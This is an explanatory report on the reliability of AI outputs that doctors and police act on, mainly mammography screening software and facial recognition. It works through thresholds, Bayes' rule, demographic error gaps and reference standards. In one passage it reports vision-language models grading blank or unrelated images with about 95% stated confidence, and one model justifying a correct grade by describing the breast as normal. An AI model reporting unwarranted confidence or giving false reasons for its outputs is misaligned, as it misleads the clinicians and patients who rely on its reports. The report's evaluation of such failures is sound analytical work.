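# Reliability and safety of machine-perceived data used for human decisions

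## How a sensor reading becomes a decision

Machine-perceived data are labels, scores, measurements and images that a learned model produces from a sensor signal and that a person then uses. These models mark suspicious areas on X-rays, compare a face on security footage with a database of photographs, and clean up noisy scans. Doctors, police officers and courts act on the results. They can seldom repeat the computation and often cannot check the result by looking at it, so they depend on earlier tests that measured the same model's mistakes on cases with known answers.

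Breast screening is a good example of the whole process because programmes keep the images and later find out who had cancer. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree (or, at some centres, if either wants a recall), readers confer and settle the case in a step called arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google software in place of the second reader, using stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, so nobody's care changed.

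### The image

A radiographer positions and compresses the breast, and a detector records how much radiation gets through. No later step can examine tissue outside the frame. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 51-year-old woman whose 2017 mammograms showed a mass near the left armpit, which a biopsy confirmed as invasive cancer. On her mammograms from the year before, the same mass lay partly outside one view, and a skin fold obscured it. The radiographer has the best chance of catching such a fault, while the woman is still in the room. A reader may notice it afterwards, but a cancer-detection model receives only the pixels. Poor positioning is not rare. In *Enhancing breast positioning quality through real-time AI feedback*, 13.3% of mammograms counted as inadequate before radiographers had live feedback from software, and 5.4% afterwards.

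The image that reaches the reader differs from what the detector recorded. The machine first corrects for defective detector elements, producing an image with far more contrast levels than the eye can distinguish. The manufacturer's software then compresses that range, adjusts the contrast and may sharpen edges or reduce noise. According to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, each manufacturer has its own proprietary processing, several versions are in use at once, and some suppliers adjust the settings to local preferences. The same breast can therefore produce different pixel values after an update. A reader may see nothing wrong in the image, but Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an X-ray vendor's software upgrade changed how well a screening model performed.

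### The model and its training

The model is a mathematical function that turns pixels into numbers. Its output depends on millions of adjustable values, called weights, which nobody sets by hand. Developers collect past mammograms and label each one, for instance with whether the woman proved to have cancer. They run an image through the model, measure how far the output is from the label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The errors shrink over many passes through the collection, and the developers then test the model on images not used in training.

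In older software, people chose the image features in advance. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* explains that a deep-learning network learns which features separate the labelled examples. This brought large gains in accuracy, but training does not favour the features a radiologist would name. If most of the cancer images come from one hospital, the network can also lower its error by using a quirk of that hospital's scanner, a kind of feature researchers call a shortcut.

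Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, contrasts learned instruments with conventional ones. Physics determines how a conventional instrument turns an observation into a quantity, and calibration keeps the instrument to that relation. In a learned instrument, the training data and modelling choices, which users can rarely access, become part of the measurement, and two systems can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

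Some facts about Google's software are public. Its training data came from 76,142 women, most of them British. Hologic machines took 88.7% of the images and Siemens machines took 0.9%, although Siemens machines make up about 16% of those in the NHS programme. On Siemens images, human readers plus software did somewhat worse than two human readers, but the comparison included only 35 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance. A reader cannot spot this kind of gap from any single output, but a hospital buying the software can ask about it.

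### Score and threshold

Google's system has one component that assesses all four standard views together, another that draws boxes around possible lesions, and a third that combines their outputs into a score for each box. The highest box score becomes the woman's score. This score ranks cases by suspicion and is not necessarily a probability.

The scores from Transpara, a rival product, are easy to misread. It grades each examination from 1 to 10. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that its makers set the scale so that each grade contains roughly a tenth of all screening examinations and grade 10 contains more than 85% of the cancers. Suppose 1,000 women attend and eight have a cancer that screening can find, which is about the rate Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report for five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy,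 fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. About 100 women would receive grade 10, and seven or eight of them would have cancer. Treating the highest score as a diagnosis would therefore be wrong for more than nine in ten of the women who received it.

The threshold is the score above which the software raises a flag. Someone has to choose it, because a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues chose theirs from old data, mostly from 2016, and then ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Detecting the problem required counting flags over hundreds of women, since no single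 mammogram would have revealed it.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a Swiss programme using a different product, which scores each examination from 0 to 100. A single threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. Among cancers that the radiologists had detected, the median score was 75 on Siemens and 28 on Philips. A radiologist who had learned on Siemens machines to treat a score of 28 as unremarkable would therefore dismiss a typical Philips cancer.

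### The screen, the readers and the recall

Google's system displays the boxes that clear the threshold but hides their scores, so a box that barely clears it looks the same as one far above it. Other designs give the reader more information, or give it later. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which Transpara's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. The radiologists looked at the images once without the software's marks before turning them on. This order is a precaution against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking when it marks nothing.

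The arbitrating readers in the London study had more information than the software because they saw the first reader's notes and, where available, the woman's earlier mammograms, which the software does not analyse. They correctly overruled the software for 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had flagged who did not have cancer. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or whose cancer was found within 39 months. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of these women. In 36 of those cases the software had not boxed the cancer correctly, so the readers were right to reject the box but still missed the cancer.

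If a screening centre recalls a healthy woman, further imaging or a biopsy will usually clear her and reveal the error, but if it sends home a woman with cancer, nobody knows until she has symptoms or comes back three years later. The woman may not know that software played any part in the decision. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, however, where software served as an additional reader in live screening, a clinician told recalled women what the software had detected.

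### One task or any question

The systems described so far each do one job, whereas a vision-language model takes an image and a question in ordinary words and answers in words. The user can ask about breast density, a fracture or the make of the scanner. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, a connecting layer converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the reply. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes one example, MedGemma, which joins a general language model to an encoder tuned on more than 33 million medical images with accompanying text. There is usually no fixed threshold, and if a user asks how sure the model is, it generates a number in the same way as the rest of its text.

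*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about mammograms. One task was to assign the BI-RADS category, the standard grading that guides whether a woman needs more tests. On the first of two image collections, the best model, MedGemma, was right 42.4% of the time, while always choosing the most common category would have been right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then replaced the mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or left it out, and offered "none of the above" as an answer. MedGemma never chose that answer on the BI-RADS questions and kept assigning categories with a stated confidence of about 95 out of 100. Another model, InternVL3, declined to choose a category in 91% of these cases. But on one real mammogram, InternVL3 gave the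 correct category, which calls for further imaging, and justified it by describing the breast as normal.

All four were small open models, and the multiple-choice format may explain some of the problems, so the results do not apply to the largest commercial systems. The older evidence on those systems is thin. *MammoWise* (2026) summarises two studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 that reported invented findings and poor detection, but newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

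Language itself is not the weak point either. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026), models trained on mammograms together with clinical text did best on images from outside their training data, while a vision-only model trained on everyday pictures beat several mammography models. Open-ended systems often lack a measured error rate for the exact question the user is asking, which single-task systems usually have.

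### Recognition, inference and reconstruction

Drawing a box around a mass is recognition, because the model marks something that a trained person could also see. A second reader can check the result, though imperfectly, by looking at the same spot, and a biopsy can resolve a disagreement.

Mirai, a risk model, infers a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within a year from a screening mammogram and gives it as a score. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* used 114,229 earlier mammograms to find the cutoff score for the top tenth of women. Part of the score may reflect a tumour that is already visible, but a radiologist cannot confirm by looking at an apparently normal breast that a woman belongs in that tenth. Checking the score requires following many women to see who develops cancer, and preferably comparing the score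 with a simpler predictor. *Radiomics, deep learning and early diagnosis in oncology* gives such a comparison for an earlier model of five-year risk. Given one woman who will develop cancer and one who will not, the model ranks the first higher about 68% of the time, compared with 62% for breast density alone.

The same output can fall on either side of this line. Kelly and colleagues report that Google's software flagged 25.0% of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds, and that it marked the exact lesion in 58.1% of the cancers it flagged. In the other flagged cases, a reader who inspects the marked box finds no cancer there, even though the woman has cancer.

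Reconstruction turns the recorded signal into an image. *Using automated software evaluation to improve the performance of breast radiographers* explains that breast tomosynthesis computes a three-dimensional image from several X-ray projections. Conventional mathematics can do this, but researchers also use generative networks, which learn to produce images resembling their training examples. *Pre-Reconstruction Processing with the Cycle-Consist Generative Adversarial Network Combined with Attention Gate* applies one to improve tomosynthesis images. These networks can hallucinate detail, adding structure that the recorded signal does not support. A second reader is little help in catching this, because the invented tissue may look natural and the reader has no other view of the breast to compare it with. Testing for such errors requires imaging an object with known contents or comparing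 the image with a fuller scan of the same patient.

### Accuracy, confidence and the decision

The common question of whether such a system "works" combines three separate questions: whether its output is accurate, whether its stated confidence is warranted, and whether people make better decisions when they use it. The answers to these questions differ for Google's software.

In a study of 115,973 women with 39 months of follow-up, Kelly and colleagues found that the system flagged 54.1% of those with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and wrongly flagged only slightly more of the healthy women. Both shares look low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years after the mammogram. The researchers also report that the system's score is not perfectly calibrated as a probability of disease, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of cancer.

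In the London study, using the software barely changed the final decisions. Either the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later surfaced between screening rounds, about twice the share that two human readers had flagged. But after arbitration, the recalls included only 8.8% of these cancers, compared with 5.9% with two human readers. Warren and colleagues concluded that the software had not led to earlier detection. It did save about 40% of the reading time, assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings.

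## Error rates and what one alert means

A system that flags some cases and not others can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so one accuracy figure cannot describe it. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, gives figures for all four outcomes in a test of the face-search software on Britain's Police National Database. Officers use this software to compare a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, with photographs that police took of people on arrest. The laboratory used pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to search about 180,000 photographs, nearly all from police custody. The database held another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches and did not in the other 3,914.

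The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Person is in the database | Person is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a match | 3,478 (hits) | 106 (false alarms) |
| Software reports nothing | 35 (misses) | 3,808 (correct silences) |
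| Total | 3,513 | 3,914 |

Sensitivity, calculated from the first column, is the share of people in the database whom the software finds, here 3,478 of 3,513, or 99.0%. Face-recognition testers call it the true positive identification rate. Specificity, calculated from the second column, is the share of people not in the database for whom the software reports no match, here 97.3%. The remaining 2.7% is the false positive identification rate.

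An officer looking at a match needs the positive predictive value, the share of reported matches that are correct, which comes from the top row. It was 97% in the laboratory test, where 3,478 of 3,584 reported matches were correct. But this figure depends heavily on the laboratory's choice to run nearly equal numbers of searches for people who were in the database and people who were not. Suppose that in real use only one search in 100 concerned someone in the database. Out of 10,000 searches, 100 would be for people in the database and would produce 99 correct matches, while the other 9,900 would produce about 267 false ones. Only 27% of the matches would then be correct, even with the same software at the same setting.

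Policing Insight, a trade publication, reports that the software British police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. That figure appears to be the sensitivity in the table above. If so, it covers only searches for people who are in the database, because the software has no correct identity to return for anyone else.

### Bayes' rule

The general method for getting from error rates to the meaning of one alert is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. Start with a group of cases in which true ones and false ones stand in some ratio, say 1 to 99. An alert keeps a share of the true cases equal to the sensitivity, and a share of the false cases equal to the false positive rate. The ratio of true to false among the alerts is therefore the starting ratio multiplied by the first share divided by the second:

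odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an alert is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the police software at 0.80, it is 99.0 ÷ 2.7, or about 37. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 37 gives odds of 37 to 99, which is the 27% probability found above by counting.

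The software returns no match for 1.0% of people in the database and 97.3% of those outside it. A search with no match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, which divides the odds that the person is in the database by almost 100.

The same rule applies to Transpara's top grade in breast screening. Women with cancer are roughly nine times as likely to receive it as women without, but a top grade raises the odds of cancer only from 8:992 to about 7:93.

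How common true cases are depends on where the system is used. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, contrasts aircraft boarding with a stadium watchlist. At the boarding gate, nearly every passenger is on the list of expected travellers, so a match is almost always right whichever algorithm is used. At the stadium, tens of thousands of people walk past each day and hardly any are on the watchlist, so an algorithm that works well at the gate may still produce mostly wrong alerts.

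### Choosing the threshold

As in breast screening, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory measured both for the police software at five settings. The last two columns below show the change from the row above per 1,000 searches, based on its rates and assuming that one search in ten is for someone in the database.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive identification rate | Extra hits | Extra false alarms |
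|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 5.5 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 0.5 | 94 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 0.3 | 176 |

Each step down the table buys fewer hits at a higher price. Where to stop depends on how bad the two errors are. Call the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F, and take a case that has probability p of being genuine. Leaving it unflagged costs p × M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × F. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

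p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M.

So if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any case with more than a 10% chance of being genuine. Bayes' rule turns this into a threshold. The odds for a case with a given score are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that score, meaning how many times more often genuine cases receive it than false ones. The best threshold is the score at which

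likelihood ratio of the score = (F ÷ M) × (odds against a genuine case before the search).

The rarer the genuine cases, the higher the threshold should be, even if neither the software nor anybody's view of the costs has changed.

Published tests rarely give the likelihood ratio of every score, but comparing neighbouring settings gives nearly the same information. Lowering the setting in the table from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 1.6 hits and about 23 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.75 is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 187 times as bad. A user who considers a miss 50 times as bad should therefore choose 0.80. If only one search in 100 concerned a person in the database, the step from 0.85 to 0.80 would require a ratio of about 155, and the same user should choose 0.85.

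No test can supply M and F. A missed match may leave an offender free, while a false match may put an innocent person under investigation, so the harms fall on different people. NIST explains that operators usually skip the calculation and pick a threshold that gives a target false positive rate, such as one that keeps the number of candidates low enough for human reviewers to handle. Many police searches have had no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, so if the person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong and only the reviewers can rule them out.

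A threshold is also valid for only one product, and often for only one version of it. Developers' similarity scores run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and none of these scores is a probability. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police said it would set its system at "0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of another company's software.

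### One comparison or thousands

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face makes one comparison. The false match rate is the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. A search compares one face with every photograph in a database, and each comparison is another opportunity for a false match. If the false match rate is f, the database holds N photographs and the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them produces a false match is (1 − f)^N. Therefore

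false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f while that product is small.

In an example from NIST, even a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison gives a search through 20,000 photographs about a 20% chance of at least one false match (18% by the exact formula).

The formula does not hold for every product. Some developers adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search. Others index the photographs so that the software does not have to compare the new face with all of them. NIST notes that with some of these methods the false positive rate stays flat as the database grows, and it advises testing searches directly instead of predicting their results from one-to-one comparisons.

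Live facial recognition runs such a search on everyone who walks past a camera, using a list of people the police want to find. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that, at a threshold of 55, Corsight's system gives a false alert for 1 in 5,700 passers-by with 18,000 photographs on the list, and for 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. Sensitivity is 89% in both cases. The false alert rate falls in proportion to the length of the list, which seems to confirm the formula.

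The published figures cannot test the formula because they assume it. Both rates come from a single run against a list of 180,000 photographs. For the shorter lists, the laboratory divided the false positive rate from that run by 10 and by 100, and assumed that the sensitivity stayed the same. Testing the formula would require running the same footage against lists of several sizes and counting the false alerts each time.

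The laboratory had a good reason to use an oversized list. Its footage came from police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, when the 401 volunteers walked past the cameras, most of them about ten times, for a total of 3,988 passes. At a rate of 1 false alert in 57,000, they would probably have set off none, leaving nothing to measure. Against 180,000 photographs they set off seven, but these came from only three people, and the standard error on the 0.17% rate is 0.13 percentage points. Within two standard errors, the true rate for the 18,000-photograph list could be as high as 1 in 2,300 or close to zero.

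If Corsight's software makes every comparison separately, seven false alerts in 3,988 passes imply a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million, which is still high enough to produce false alerts on a busy street.

### One listed person in a crowd of 10,000

Suppose 10,000 people walk past the camera and one of them is on the list of 18,000. At the laboratory's rates, the system would produce an average of 0.89 correct alerts and 1.75 false ones (9,999 ÷ 5,700), so about 34% of alerts would be correct. An alert is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, though it raises the probability that the person is on the list from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3.

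If the list has 1,800 photographs and still includes the wanted person, the expected number of false alerts falls to 0.18 and the share of alerts that are correct rises to about 84%.

That improvement depends on whom the police remove from the list. If they removed nine in ten names at random, the chance that the wanted person in the crowd is still on the list would also fall to one in ten. Expected correct alerts would drop to 0.089, compared with 0.18 false ones, and the share of alerts that are correct would return to 34%. A shorter list makes alerts more trustworthy only if the people kept on it are more likely to walk past that camera than the people removed.

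With the longer list, having ten listed people in the crowd would also bring the share of correct alerts to about 84%. Lower sensitivity would reduce the share. Biometric Update reports that in Essex Police's own field test with paid actors, Corsight's system found 50.7% of the listed people at the same threshold. With an unchanged false alert rate, that sensitivity would make about 22% of alerts correct.

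Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. The National Physical Laboratory uses this as a benchmark. In the crowd of 10,000, a system at the limit would produce an average of ten false alerts and 0.89 correct ones, so about 8% of its alerts would be right. A cap on the false positive rate limits how many passers-by the police stop wrongly, but it doesn't guarantee that a given alert is likely to be right, because that also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd.

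### Wrong alerts per face and per alert

The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports on a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Over 100 deployments, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065% of faces scanned and takes it as a sign of high accuracy.

The nine wrong alerts were 0.00065% of the faces scanned and 3.1% of the alerts. The first percentage is a passer-by's risk of triggering a wrong alert, about 1 in 153,000 per scan. It would be 0% for a camera that never raised an alert. Anyone deciding whether to stop a person needs the second percentage, which measures how often an alert is wrong.

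The 3.1% is still a good result. If it holds up, about 97 in 100 alerts in Western Australia were correct, far more than in the imaginary crowd above. One reason is that the system raised a correct alert for about one face in 4,900, so listed people were at least twice as common as the one in 10,000 assumed there. The other is that its false alert rate per face was far below the laboratory's figure for Corsight with 18,000 photographs. The force says it used a conservative threshold, and the length of its list would also affect that rate. Neither percentage includes listed people the system missed, so the trial figures can't be used to estimate sensitivity.

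The likelihood that an alert is wrong can vary even within one trial. At the Perth Royal Show, three deployments scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about a third of the trial's usual number per face. If false alerts occurred there at the trial's average rate, one or two of the 15, or roughly 10%, would have been wrong. This is an estimate, not a count, but the share of alerts that are wrong does reliably rise when fewer listed people pass by.

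"Correct" in these figures means only that the system identified the right person. Police made 122 arrests during the trial and identified 146 registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to. The force says an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest.

A count of zero false alerts can also mislead. According to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the Essex system has scanned 353,000 faces without a false match since it returned to use. If that count is right and the scans were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 118,000 (by the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials). At the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800, that many scans would be expected to produce about six false alerts. The Essex list may have been shorter or the threshold higher, or the laboratory's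 rate, which depended on three volunteers, may have been too high.

### What the average hides

So far this report has given one false positive rate for each system. The National Physical Laboratory broke down its results for the Police National Database software by ethnicity, sex and age, and these showed that the average false positive rate was accurate for almost nobody.

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 | Sensitivity at 0.90 |
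|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At 0.80, the 60 Black women among the 401 volunteers must have accounted for more than half of the false positives. The rate for white subjects reflects only one or two searches that returned a false positive, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain. But the differences between white subjects and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, are far too large to be due to chance.

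A match is stronger evidence for some groups than for others. The likelihood ratio at 0.80 was about 37 overall, about 10 for Black women and roughly 2,500 for white people. If one search in ten concerns a person in the database, about 80% of all matches would be correct. The figure would be only 53% for searches with a Black woman's photograph and more than 99% for those with a white person's. An officer who had learned to trust the software mostly from cases with white suspects would be badly wrong about its matches for other suspects.

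Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes most of the false positives, and the laboratory judged the remaining differences between groups too small to assess as statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group. But the software then misses more people, and does so unevenly, failing to find 17% of the Black men and only 1% of the Asian men. Someone has to decide whether this inequality is more tolerable than unequal false positives. It arguably is, because a missed match usually does the person in the photograph no harm, though it may leave a victim's case unsolved.

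In this kind of search, a false match harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the submitted photograph, because they may become a suspect. These lookalikes mostly belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so who is harmed also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the submitted photographs matched the ethnic and sex profile of arrests in 2021–22. At the very loose threshold of 0.70, white men then made up 29% of the top candidates that the software wrongly returned, compared with 4% when it searched equally for all groups. The laboratory concluded that the mix of submitted photographs can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

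That is true of the totals, but the disparity reappears when they are divided by the arrest figures. White men were 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. Asian men were 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false candidates, and Black women were 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false candidates. These results all depend on a test database that contained about 30,000 photographs from each combination of ethnicity and sex. Real databases are not balanced like this, and a group with more photographs offers more chances of a false match.

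The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version is 5.9 and quotes the company as saying that upgrades have significantly reduced bias. Checking that claim would require another test.

A disparity can go undetected when an evaluation records too few errors, as Corsight's live system shows. At the lenient threshold of 40, with 180,000 photographs on the list, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positive rates of 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. At a threshold of 50, with the rates scaled to a list of 18,000, Black women would set off false alerts about once in 375 passes. That is well above the police guidance of 1 in 1,000, although the average for everybody, 1 in 1,900, is within it. The laboratory judged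 the system not equitable at 50.

The laboratory judged the system equitable at a setting of 55, where it found no statistically significant difference between groups. But only seven false alerts remained at that setting, from one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man, and the laboratory says this is too few to reveal a difference. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the software treats groups alike. This may matter less to a police force, since fewer false alerts means fewer people wrongly stopped in every group.

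### The replacement and the best current systems

The UK Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the earlier test with this algorithm and the same volunteers. In all 3,513 searches for people in the database, the correct photograph came first with a score of at least 3,981. In the 3,914 other searches, no photograph scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores gives 100% sensitivity and no false positives for every group.

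The laboratory also moved the threshold out of the gap to see what errors the new software would make. At a setting with an overall false positive rate of 2%, the rates were 1.5% for white people, 2.4% for both Asian and Black people, and 3.8% for Black women, differences that could be due to chance. The old software had a similar overall rate at a threshold of 0.80, but the differences between groups were much larger. On this evidence, the new software is more accurate and its error rates vary less between groups. With a much stricter threshold, it began to miss people, and it missed some groups more than others. At 95% overall sensitivity, it found 98.3% of Asian men and 90.2% of Black women.

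A perfect score on 401 people does not rule out errors. If all 3,914 searches were independent, the same rule of three would put the upper limit on the false positive rate at about 0.08%. They were not independent, because each volunteer supplied around ten photographs. Applied to people instead of photographs, the rule allows for up to 0.7% of individuals having a lookalike in the database that the test did not reveal.

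The photographs were also easy to match. Every face was in focus with the eyes open and visible, and about 200 pixels separated the pupils. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) lists security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as the usual sources of images for real searches. The laboratory acknowledges that poorer images can shift the scores of both true and false matches. The gap between the two sets of scores may then narrow or close. The Home Office plans to base its settings on this test and other evidence, and to monitor the service in use.

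Policing Insight reports that the top 16 algorithms in NIST's ranking all miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when the false positive rate is held at 0.3%. Those rates apply to NIST's photographs and databases. If the same false positive rate applied to the crowd of 10,000, there would be 30 false alerts for every correct one, although a street watchlist would usually be much shorter than a national database and the rate correspondingly lower.

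Error rates still differ between groups despite high average accuracy. In NIST's demographic results, one algorithm returned false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. Part of that gap arose because the test database contained more than three times as many East Asian women, but correcting for this would still leave a factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Large differences are therefore avoidable, but a buyer cannot assume that a product ranked near the top for accuracy is free of them.

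Age widens the spread further. NIST set one algorithm from the company Innovatrics to an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000 and compared photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and country. The algorithm falsely matched one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. Misses depend heavily on the photograph. A camera may underexpose dark skin, or point at the wrong angle for someone very tall or very short. Better lighting and positioning can fix much of that. A better camera doesn't fix false matches, which occur even between excellent portraits because the algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from some groups. This can happen if its training data included too few people from those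 groups.

A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture. NIST therefore advises setting the threshold by the group with the most false positives, after a test that includes the people the operator will search for. In the laboratory's test of the old police software, eliminating false matches among Black women required a threshold of 0.90. At that threshold, the software failed to find about one in 12 of all the people who were in the database.

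## What error rates are measured against

To mark an output right or wrong, a tester needs another source for the truth, called the reference standard. The National Physical Laboratory had an excellent reference standard for face recognition because it knew who its 401 volunteers were. Hospitals and police forces rarely have anything as good. Experts may disagree about the truth, investigators may check only the cases the system flagged, or the truth may take years to emerge. Any of these problems can greatly change a published error rate without any change in the system.

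### When experts disagree

For many medical images, the reference standard is the judgement of a panel. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), three experienced radiologists each graded old mammograms from women whose breast cancer was found later, mixed with 90 from women without cancer. They used a five-point scale, then settled the doubtful cases together. The panel decided that 82 of the cancer patients' mammograms showed no abnormality. For 42 of those 82, at least one radiologist had given a grade of 3 or higher, which was enough to require a discussion under the study's rules. Many of the same images would have been labelled differently if the study had used a single reader, or had counted one radiologist's suspicion as an abnormality.

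Even a few wrong labels can make a system look much less accurate than it is when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the experts mislabel 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. They would label 140 patients as sick, of whom 95 are sick and 45 are healthy. A perfect system would flag only the 100 sick patients. It would therefore flag only 95 of the 140 labeled sick, and its measured sensitivity would be 68%.

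Wrong labels can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If the developers trained it on labels from the same experts who labeled the test data, it may have learned their mistakes, and the test will then count those mistakes as correct.

### Checking only the flagged cases

A biopsy is a better standard than an opinion, but doctors perform one only when they suspect disease. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening, eight of them have cancer, and the readers recall 40 women, including five of the eight. Tests on those 40 find the five cancers. Nobody tests the other 960, so that month's records show only five cancers, and the readers caught all of them. The measured sensitivity is therefore 100%, although the readers found only five of the eight cancers, or 63%.

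This is verification bias, which arises when a system's output, or the decision it feeds into, determines which cases anyone checks against the truth. It doesn't distort the positive predictive value, which depends only on the flagged cases (here five in 40).

In tests on stored images, the software may flag a woman whom the original readers sent home without a biopsy. The study will count that flag as a false alarm unless someone finds out what happened to her afterwards.

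### Interval cancers

Cancer registries make this kind of follow-up possible. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The Swiss programme that Subelack and colleagues studied invites women every two years and counts cancers that appear within 24 months, whereas Kelly and colleagues followed British women for 39 months. A longer window includes more cancers, so the same readers would appear less sensitive.

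Between 2010 and 2019 the Swiss programme screened 151,233 women and recorded 268 interval cancers. The researchers excluded 26 of these, including cases of a benign condition. Of the other 242, the software under test could read the stored mammograms for only 119, because the rest came from older, incompatible machines.

The panel found no abnormality in 82 of the 119 cases (68.9%), even in hindsight. Some of those tumours may have been too small to show, or may not yet have existed. A woman who finds a lump a year after a clear mammogram would still count all 119 as misses, because she needs to know how often a clear result precedes cancer. A hospital checking whether its readers overlook visible tumours would count only the other 37.

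The choice also changes the software's measured performance. The software, iCAD's ProFound AI, scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. At a threshold of 50, it flagged 25.2% of all 119 interval cancers, but 51.4% of the 37 that the panel could see. Among the 82 that the panel could not see, it flagged 13.4%, the same share as in a comparison population without breast cancer. Subelack and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the software can identify risk in some mammograms where radiologists saw nothing.

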